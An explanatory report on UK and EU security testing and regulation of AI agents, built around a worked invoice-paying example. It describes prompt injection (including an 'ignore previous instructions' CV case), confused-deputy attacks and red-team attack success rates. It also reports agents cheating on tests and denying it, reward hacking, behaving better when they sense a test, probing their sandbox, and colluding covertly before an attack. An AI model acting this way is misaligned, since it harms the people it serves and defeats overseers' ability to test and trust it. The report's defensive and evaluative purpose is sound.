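# How the UK and the EU test and regulate the security of AI agents

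## What is an AI agent, and what does assurance of one involve?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, data and permissions. A company might have one pay supplier invoices or fix faults in a program, and the agent chooses the steps and carries them out with little human supervision. Assurance means producing evidence that a system meets stated requirements, so that others can rely on it. For security, the evidence has to cover both what an attacker could make the agent do and what the agent might get wrong on its own. Government testers, regulators, standards bodies and private certifiers share this work in the UK and the European Union, and much of the law they apply predates AI agents.

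Official statistics on business use of AI seldom count agents separately. In June 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI, and 18% used large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting models that most current agents run on. The ONS list of technologies does not include agents. Technopolis Group and IFF Research surveyed 3,500 UK businesses for the government in early 2025 and found that agents were the least used type of AI among businesses that had adopted any. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), McKinsey's annual global survey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year before. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Because the survey is global, its figures are a better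 guide to the trend than to the level of use in Britain or Europe.

### The parts of an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, divides an LLM-based agent system into the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. It also includes privileges, the permissions that determine what the agent may do with its tools.

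An assistant that searches the web before answering a question has several of these parts but isn't an agent. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), in which four UK regulators work together, distinguishes agents by the actions they take. Its paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent as using what it retrieves in a loop of planning and acting, often by calling other software, until it has completed a task of several steps.

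Suppose a small wholesaler has given its agent one standing instruction, to pay supplier invoices when they are due. On Monday an invoice for £1,840 arrives by email.

The agent first reads its data sources, the inbox and the supplier records. Anyone can send an email, so a forged invoice with a fraudster's bank details arrives by the same route as a real one. The model then processes the text and produces the next action. It may misread the sum as £18,400, or treat a sentence in the email as an instruction. The agent's memory also contains a note from last month that this supplier has changed banks. If the note came from a fraudulent message, Monday's payment goes to the wrong account even though Monday's invoice is genuine.

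The agent then plans the job as a series of steps: match the invoice to an order, check the amount, pay, and file the receipt. It may find a shortcut at this stage. If company policy requires a manager's approval for payments above £1,000, the agent could split the invoice into two payments of £920, which would get it paid but defeat the purpose of the policy. Researchers call this specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots.

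To pay, the agent calls tools, here the bank's payment interface and an accounting program. Tools return text to the model, so a compromised tool can also return instructions. Whether the payment goes through depends on the agent's permissions. Each of these faults can lose money if the agent's credentials cover any sum to any account. If the credentials were limited to known accounts and payments up to £2,000, the bank would reject the forged details and the misread sum, but the two payments of £920 would still go through.

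Faults can also spread from one agent to another. If a second agent prepares the cash-flow forecast from the first agent's records, it inherits the error and may act on it. The five countries' agencies call this a cascading failure and consider it one reason agents are harder to secure than traditional digital systems.

### Prompt injection, excessive permissions and the confused deputy

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate uses hidden text to tell the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the system does so. The candidate needs only to be able to send the system a document.

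David C is a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's technical authority on cyber security. He wrote his December 2025 article for engineers who think they have seen this problem before. In SQL injection, an attack nearly 30 years old, someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's data so that the database can never interpret the data as a command. An LLM can't separate them this way, because it receives one stream of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nothing inside the model marks one passage as an instruction and another as data. Developers can train a model to give priority to its owner's instructions, or label outside text as untrusted, and both make a successful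 attack less likely. David C thinks there is a good chance that nothing will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely.

An agent with excessive permissions can cause harm even without a skilled attacker. Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Organisations often break it at the design stage because broad access saves trouble later. The agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Any mistake the bot makes, or any attack on it, can then affect the whole organisation's calendar.

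A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with less access misuses to do what they could not do directly. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives an agent that installs software patches broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because it has permission to delete the logs and nothing in the system checks whether the insider does. Such misuse is also hard to detect, because when an agent acts under its own trusted identity, the audit log shows an authorised program performing authorised operations.

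The three problems make one another worse. Engineers can usually fix a conventional confused deputy, but David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" because the way it works makes it susceptible to injected text. An attacker whose injection succeeds can do as much damage as one with direct access to the agent's tools. Even if few injections succeed in a test, an attacker can keep trying until one does, and what happens then depends on the agent's permissions and on controls outside the model. Anyone vouching for an agent therefore needs evidence about those permissions and controls as well as the test results.

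### Four things to assure

If the wholesaler's insurer wants proof that the invoice agent is secure, it has to decide whether the proof should cover the model, the system that a software vendor built on the model, the wholesaler's deployment of that system, or how the wholesaler manages its use of AI.

A developer or a government laboratory can test the model alone, for example by planting instructions in a thousand documents and counting how often the model follows them. The result applies only to those documents and settings, and doesn't cover a payment tool or memory store that a vendor adds later. The agencies also say that LLM-based agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so a good score may make the model look better than it is.

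The vendor can test the finished system, typically in a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach or change) and with its own default settings, but customers then change those settings. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation runs an agent that sorts customer support tickets, and connects a third-party scheduling component to it without properly reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker who compromises that component can call account-management functions, and then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A test of the support agent as sold would not have covered the scheduling component, because the customer added it.

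Testing the deployment itself closes that gap only until the deployment changes, which happens whenever someone connects another inbox or the developer replaces the underlying model. The agencies describe a procurement agent whose owner reviewed its permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually came to rely on its output, and eventually an attacker who compromised a minor tool could alter contracts and approve payments.

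Keeping up with such changes is a management task, which includes deciding who keeps the list of agents, who reviews their access and who has the authority to switch one off. An auditor can examine all this, for example against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. But the auditor looks at procedures and samples of records, and doesn't test the invoice agent by attacking it. A company with an orderly review process can still have an agent with a dangerous permission that no review has caught yet.

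So evidence about one of these objects narrows the questions about the next but doesn't settle them. If a vendor knows that a model follows planted instructions in one attempt out of fifty, it knows that the payment limits must hold whatever the model does. The harder problem is that different parties hold the evidence. The model's developer has the test results but cannot see the wholesaler's settings, while the wholesaler knows its settings but usually has neither the access nor the skill to test the model.

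### The vocabulary of assurance

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model or agent can do, or how it behaves, under set conditions. It produces a finding, such as the share of planted instructions that an agent followed, and may have no pass mark. In an audit, someone with some independence compares records and practice with set criteria. An auditor at the wholesaler might sample fifty payments above £1,000 and check that a manager approved each one.

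Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product or system meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. It can draw on evaluations and audits, and it ends in a formal conclusion. Under EU product law, the manufacturer often carries out the assessment itself and signs a declaration, and an independent body takes part only for certain products. In certification, an outside body always states in writing that a product, process or management system meets stated requirements, usually those of a standard. Each certificate applies only within its scope, so a certificate for the wholesaler's management system does not cover the invoice agent.

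The requirements come from sources that differ in legal force. A statute binds everyone within its scope, and breaking it can lead to penalties. The EU's closest equivalent is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Regulators publish guidance on how they read the law and what they expect. Guidance does not normally create new legal duties, but a firm that ignores it will find it harder to defend its conduct. Some regulators' papers have even less force. The DRCF, for example, states that its paper on agents does not indicate any member's current or future policy.

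A technical standard is a specification that experts in a standards body have agreed on. One example is the baseline cyber security requirements for AI from ETSI, the European telecommunications body, to which David C matches his advice. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. EU law also has harmonised standards, which fall between voluntary and compulsory. Once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why.

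### Who does what in the UK and the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies across sectors and grades AI systems by risk. It has no separate category for agents, so it regulates them as AI systems. Most of its duties fall on the provider, the person or organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Some fall on the deployer, the person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work.

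The UK has no such statute. Its regulators apply the laws they already enforce, and the four in the DRCF agree that these laws cover agents. A single shopping assistant could raise questions of data protection, network security, financial regulation, online safety, competition and consumer law. The DRCF adds that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the legal responsibility of the organisation using it.

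The two approaches overlap. Companies in the EU also have to follow data protection, consumer and cyber security law when they use agents, and a British company that sells an AI system in the EU has to comply with the AI Act. The clearest practical difference is that the EU requires providers of some categories of system to assemble evidence before sale, whereas a UK regulator more often examines an agent after a firm has started using it.

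| Body | What it can do about agents |
|---|---|
| **UK** | |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests advanced AI models and publishes research; relies on developers' cooperation and cannot block a release |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Issues security guidance and helps with serious cyber incidents; cannot fine |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Enforces data protection law; can investigate, order changes and fine |
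| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Authorises and supervises financial firms; can restrict their business and fine |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Enforces competition and consumer law; can impose special requirements on the largest technology firms |
| Ofcom | Regulates telecoms, broadcasting and online safety; can investigate and fine |
| **EU** | |
| AI Office, part of the European Commission | Supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and sit behind most agents; can demand information and evaluate models, and the Commission can fine |
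| National market surveillance authorities | Enforce the AI Act's rules on AI systems; can order a provider to correct or withdraw one |
| Notified bodies | Carry out conformity assessments where the law requires an independent assessor |
| CEN and CENELEC | Write European standards, including harmonised ones; no enforcement powers |
| ENISA, the EU cyber security agency | Advises, and prepares certification schemes; does not supervise the companies that use agents |
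| National data protection authorities | Enforce the EU's data protection law; can investigate, order changes and fine |

The UK entries in this table are less settled than the EU ones. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would be broken up and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, so older documents that place the institute in that department are out of date. In October, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew. The same month, Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that ministers were planning to adjust legislation and make new arrangements for incident response, measures that fall well short of a British AI Act.

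## How do government evaluators test the security of agents?

AISI began testing advanced AI systems in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers give it access voluntarily, often before release. Some of its tests measure capability, meaning what an agent can do when somebody tells it to, such as breaking into a company's network. Others measure robustness by attacking the agent and counting how often it does what the attacker wants. AISI also studies whether agents misbehave when nobody has asked them to.

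The wholesaler whose agent pays invoices mostly needs to know how robust that agent is. Capability also matters, because a hijacked agent's abilities and permissions limit the harm it can do, and because criminals can use capable agents to attack the wholesaler.

### An evaluation, step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a forged email can make the invoice agent pay a fraudster. The evaluator first defines the threat: who the attacker is, what they can reach and what counts as harm. Here the attacker can send emails but has no password, and the harm is a payment to an account the wholesaler never approved. An attacker who had already compromised the accounting program would need a separate test.

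The evaluator then turns the threat into a task with a clear end point. The agent gets its usual instruction to pay invoices when they are due, and some of the invoices in its inbox contain planted instructions. The evaluator also includes genuine invoices, because an agent that refused every invoice would resist every attack but be useless.

To avoid risking real money, evaluators run the agent in a sandbox with a fake inbox, fake supplier records and a payment interface that moves no money. Building a good sandbox is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent called OpenClaw, running in a sandbox on AISI's own research platform, had worked out the organisation's name and the identity of a human operator despite countermeasures. Sandboxes also have to protect people outside the test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)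 describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that AISI introduced after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people.

The evaluator then sets up the tools and the scaffold, the code that passes the results of each tool call back to the model and asks for the next step. AISI released Inspect, its free software for this work, in spring 2024. An Inspect task combines a set of test cases, a solver (the model or agent that attempts them) and a scorer. An evaluator can change the model without changing the rest, and other laboratories can rerun the same test because the code is open. AISI has since added a toolkit for sandboxes and a collection of ready-made evaluations.

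A model can respond differently to the same email, so the evaluator runs each case several times. Every run has a limit on steps, tokens, time or money, which keeps tests affordable and comparable, as AISI explained in its work on test budgets.

A program can score the invoice test by checking each payment against the list of approved accounts. When success is a matter of judgement, evaluators often have a second model grade the attempts and people check the disputed cases. AISI reports the pass rate as the main figure from its pre-release tests. This is often written pass@k, and is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that two models with similar pass rates may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress, and that software bugs can distort the result.

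A model can also pass a test by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that all five leading models it checked had cheated in its cyber tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most did not admit it when questioned. Evaluators therefore have to read transcripts as well as count passes, and AISI has released two tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, to help with the reading.

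The final report should give the exact model version, the tools, the budget and the number of attempts alongside the score. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or tight limits in the test.

### AISI's cyber results in 2026

Most of AISI's published numbers on agents come from two kinds of cyber test, narrow tasks and cyber ranges. The narrow tasks are self-contained capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The cyber ranges are simulated company networks in which the agent must complete many linked steps.

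In December 2025 AISI reported that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Four months later it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a cyber range with a 32-step attack that runs from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

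AISI then tested a newer version of the same model and published the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to establish that the newer version is better at The Last Ones, because three successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and six with one between about 26% and 88%. The runs do show that both versions can complete it, which is the main question for a capability test. The cyber ranges are also easy targets in some respects, since they represent small networks without active defenders and the agent starts with a foothold inside.

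The May report also contains AISI's most quoted finding, which concerns the narrow tasks. AISI defines each task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures to estimate the model's time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a time horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

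In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which amounts to nearly sixfold growth in a year. The previous November, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or nearly threefold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then had time horizons well above the faster trend, and in May AISI could not yet tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of faster growth.

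The estimate has weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite had become too easy to measure the best models properly. But the pre-Mythos doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and other groups' tests on different tasks show similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software engineering tests of METR, a research non-profit. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024, using a 50% success threshold.

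AISI reported in July that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a developer's supervision, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. When AISI finds a capability in a closed model, defenders therefore have roughly half a year to prepare before open-weight models can match it.

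In later work, AISI also studies what agents do with these skills without being asked. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Scores depend on the tools and effort allowed

AISI chose the limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare old models with new ones, and acknowledged that the limit understated what the new ones could do. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the size of this understatement by running models at a range of token budgets. On the narrow cyber tasks, the best models had a time horizon of roughly two hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million.

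The 14-hour figure calls for caution because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours in May. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the figure exceeds the length of any task the models attempted. But individual tasks also show that models can do more with larger token budgets. They solved about 8% of the narrow tasks only with a budget of at least ten million tokens, and no model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million.

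The number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the evaluator records a failure even though the agent only ran out of tokens. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

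More tokens don't help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help mainly when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code it has written.

AISI now tests models at several budgets and looks for the point where the score stops rising. This costs money, and it takes time that evaluators may not have. Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). AISI has published a program, optstop, that ends runs once an estimate is precise enough and uses the savings to refine estimates that are still uncertain.

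Robustness tests are also limited because their scores depend on how hard the attackers try. In February 2026 AISI presented an automated technique that broke through the safeguards of the best-defended systems. A model that had withstood a week of manual attacks might still have failed against this technique.

### Joint testing and the EU AI Office

Two institutes can test the same model and get different scores if they use different tools and budgets. Government institutes set up what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science partly to deal with this problem. In July 2025 AISI published an account of the network's joint exercise on agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security threats. The exercise was meant to improve testing methods, so it is more useful to evaluators than to buyers comparing products.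 The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice and open questions in measurement.

Pairs of institutes also test individual models together. AISI and its US counterpart ran joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In July 2026 AISI and the US body, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

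The EU AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models, and EU law requires developers of the most capable ones to run their own evaluations. The Office appears not to have published any results from testing agents. A European company that wants a published figure from a government evaluator will therefore probably have to use a British or American one, produced for a purpose other than compliance with the AI Act.

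### How easily can an attacker hijack an agent?

The largest public data set on this question that AISI has helped produce comes from a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran in March and April 2025. AISI and several AI developers sponsored it, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for a prize pool of $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a set of simulated tools, a policy for the agent to follow and a definition of a successful attack. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Automated judges first decided whether each attack had succeeded, and experts from AISI heard appeals.

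The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The organisers report a higher success rate, 12.7%, because they divide successes by sessions, and a session could contain many attempts. They also separate direct attacks, which the user types into the chat, from indirect ones, which are hidden in material that the agent reads.

| What the attacker got the agent to do | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
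|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopt a harmful or unauthorised objective | 7.0% | not tested |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

In the row on prohibited actions, agents resisted fairly well when users asked for a forbidden action, but did much worse when the request was in a document or a log. This is the important row for the wholesaler because an invoice is that kind of document.

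The organisers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks into a benchmark and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one query per scenario, attacks worked in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries, they worked against most models in nearly all scenarios. The attacks were chosen because they had already worked, so an average attacker would do worse. Still, attacks that broke a robust model often broke other models too, and larger or more capable models were not consistently harder to break.

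Developers have since replaced the models of early 2025, so the percentages no longer describe the models companies use. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, publishes results for current models on 17 benchmarks, including one on indirect prompt injection. According to its figures for chemical misuse, a single attempt to talk a model out of its safeguards has a 1.4% chance of working on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The attacker in that test is the user, so the closest comparison is with the direct attacks of 2025, though it is a loose one because the scenarios and attacks differ.

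The tracker also covers agents that misbehave without an attacker. It tests for reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. One agent, asked to free space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, so the choice of model matters a good deal to anyone building an agent.

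### From a test score to a risk

A success rate of 1% sounds reassuring until one asks how often the attacker can try. If a single attack succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 1.4%, an attacker would reach a 50% chance after about 50 attempts.

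Even if the invoice agent resists all n planted instructions, its true failure rate could be above zero, but the evaluator can calculate an upper limit. If the failure rate is q, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − q)^n. That chance drops to 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So the upper limit is about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 100 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 300, about 1%.

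The wholesaler's supplier runs 300 attacks, all of which fail, and reports that the success rate per attack is below 1%. A fraudster who sends 100 forged invoices could still have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. To push that chance below 5%, the success rate per attack would have to be about 0.05%, and showing this would take nearly 6,000 tests with no successful attack. Having the bank reject payments to unknown accounts is much cheaper than running that many tests.

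Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent, and they rarely are. If an agent always falls for one type of message and never for another, repeating the second type doesn't help the attacker, and the first formula overstates the danger. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. Repeats can also make the upper limit from the second formula too low. If an evaluator runs 25 scenarios five times each and no attack succeeds in the 125 runs, the formula gives an upper limit of 2.4%. But if all five repeats of a scenario always turned out the same way, the evaluator would have only 25 independent results, and the limit would be about 12%. In either case, the limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

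### Models that recognise a test

These calculations also assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that in 96% of runs of one alignment test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI also found that newer models were harder to oversee in several other ways.

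A model that suspects a test may still behave the same way, so the 96% alone doesn't show that the result was wrong. The little evidence on whether behaviour changes is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the researcher added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made hardly any difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and the researcher calls it very tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would make an agent look far more secure in a test than it is.

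OpenAI's researchers found the opposite bias. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behavior in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated had little effect, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false. On this account, the bias arises because agents guess wrongly what the evaluator wants to see.

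An evaluator therefore can't simply subtract a few points from every score. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) take a more careful approach in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, looked for sabotage of safety research, and separately tested whether the models could tell such scenarios from real deployment. OpenAI can also track the gap between tests and real use directly, because it has records of real use, which a government institute usually doesn't have.

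### What tests of single agents miss

Nearly all the results so far come from tests of one agent working alone. A company that runs several agents also needs to know whether they would fail together. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses, so a message that hijacks one agent may well hijack others built on related models. Agents can also fail together through cascading failures, in which one agent acts on another's error.

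When agents' failures are linked, a low average failure rate may hide a small chance that a large part of the group fails at once. Suppose that each of ten agents falls for 1% of attacks. The chance that one attack defeats all ten is negligible if their failures are independent, but 1% if they all share the same weakness. Testing each agent alone would give the same score in both cases.

Agents can also work together in ways their operators did not intend. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents communicated and cooperated with one another before they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

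The wholesaler has only two agents, so an evaluator could easily test them together. A company with ten agents has 45 possible pairs and more than a thousand possible groups, so its evaluator has to choose which combinations to test.

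## What security measures does the UK recommend for agents?

The NCSC gives the UK's advice on securing agents in two main documents. It published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with the Australian Signals Directorate and their partner agencies on 1 May 2026. It then issued its own interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had authorised.

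The five countries' agencies write in the joint guidance that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to reliably test whether an agent is secure. They therefore advise organisations to assume that an agent may behave unexpectedly, and to limit in advance the damage it could do.

### Five categories of risk

The agencies group the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability.

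Privilege risks come from an agent's permissions and include excessive access and stolen identities. Agents identify themselves to other software with secret keys or tokens, and an attacker who steals one can pose as the agent. Organisations make this easier when they share one key among several agents or never change their keys.

Design and configuration risks come from mistakes in setting up the system. For example, if software checks an agent's permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit an approval that should have expired. Behaviour risks arise when agents pursue a goal in a way their developers did not intend. Some of this behaviour is deceptive, such as finding a vulnerability and concealing it.

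Structural risks arise from the connections between agents and tools. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a small coordination fault makes a group of agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true, and one agent selects a malicious tool that sends harmful instructions back to the group.

Accountability risks arise when somebody has to explain what happened after the fact. If one agent planned a payment, another retrieved the details and a third sent the money, investigators may be unable to establish which of them caused an error. They also can't always reproduce the events, because the same prompt can produce different actions.

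### From a compromised tool to a misleading log

Several of these risks combine in the agencies' scenario about the procurement agent whose owner reviewed its permissions only at launch. To avoid delays, the owner had given the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts.

An attacker compromises a minor tool that nobody had considered risky and uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests. The requests trick the agent into approving payments with its own permissions (a "confused deputy" attack), and no alert goes off.

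The audit log correctly records that the procurement agent approved a payment, but an investigator who reads only that entry will assume the payment was routine, which gives the attacker more time.

This log names the right agent but does not show where the request came from, so giving the agent its own identity would not have fixed the log. The agencies recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, which could help the investigator trace the request to the compromised tool. They also recommend running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log.

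### Measures from design to operation

The joint guidance contains well over a hundred recommendations, arranged by stage. The table lists the main ones and shows how they apply to the wholesaler's invoice agent.

| Stage | Main measures | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Give each agent a cryptographic identity and list it in a register; build in points where a person must approve | The accounting program refuses requests from any agent that is not on the register |
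| Development | Attack the agent in a sandbox; restrict it to approved versions of tools; stop it from changing its own permissions | The vendor sends it forged invoices before releasing it |
| Deployment | Start with little access and add more gradually; make the agent stop and ask when it is uncertain | It drafts payments for a month before it may send any |
| Operation | Monitor its actions as well as its output; issue powerful credentials only when a task needs them; require approval for actions that are hard to reverse | A manager approves each new payee |

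The agencies' design advice is mainly for developers, and their development advice is for developers and vendors. A wholesaler that buys its agent controls only the last two stages and has to ask its vendor about the others.

Along with these measures, the agencies give stricter advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs an agent, since simplifying or abolishing the process may be safer.

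On 15 May the NCSC summarised the guidance for a British audience in *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026). The NCSC particularly emphasises human accountability. Before connecting an agent to real systems, an organisation should decide who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. These people also need the authority and the incentive to intervene. At the wholesaler, a clerk who can stop the agent but is blamed for every late payment might hesitate to stop it.

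### The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026

The NCSC wrote its August advice mainly for organisations that give agents significant autonomy. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, it recommends deciding how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing any controls. The advice distinguishes three levels of human involvement:

- **Human in the loop:** a person approves actions before the agent takes them.
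- **Human on the loop:** the agent acts without waiting for approval, while a person monitors it and can intervene.
- **Human out of the loop:** the agent acts without human review.

The invoice agent could work at any of these levels. A manager might approve every payment, watch payments as they go out, or learn about them only afterwards. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends keeping human oversight and adding technical controls that work whether or not anyone is watching.

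The organisation should then write down what the agent may do, what it must never do, and when it has to stop and ask. Instructions alone are not enough, because an agent on a long task may compress its earlier context and lose an important constraint. The NCSC therefore suggests repeating critical constraints. It also warns against relying on the safeguards built into a model, because attackers can bypass them.

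The main technical control is a sandbox, which the NCSC advises for every agent. In the previous section, a sandbox was a place to test an agent, but here the agent does its real work inside one. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, sets out the four levels of network access in the advice:

| Level | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | Anything on the internet |
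| 2 | Only destinations on an approved list |
| 3 | Only the service that runs its AI model |
| 4 | Nothing outside the sandbox, which contains the model as well |

The NCSC recommends blocking all connections by default and allowing only those a task requires. The invoice agent has to reach the bank and the inbox, so level 2 is the strictest level that works without a redesign. A similar scale covers hardware, from an agent that shares a machine with other programs to one that has dedicated equipment. Because an agent might find a flaw in its sandbox and escape, the NCSC recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks on each layer.

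Network limits matter even for an agent that can only read. Heaton points out that a planted instruction could make such an agent put private data into a web address and visit it, which sends the data to whoever runs the site. An approved list of destinations blocks that route, though an attacker might still get data out through a destination on the list, such as the email service.

Each agent should also have its own identity, separate from any staff member's, with short-lived credentials that cover only its task. Turner describes a further precaution, in which an intermediary program adds the credentials to the agent's requests so that the agent never sees them. The wholesaler's agent could then use the bank's payment interface without holding a password that a forged email might trick it into revealing.

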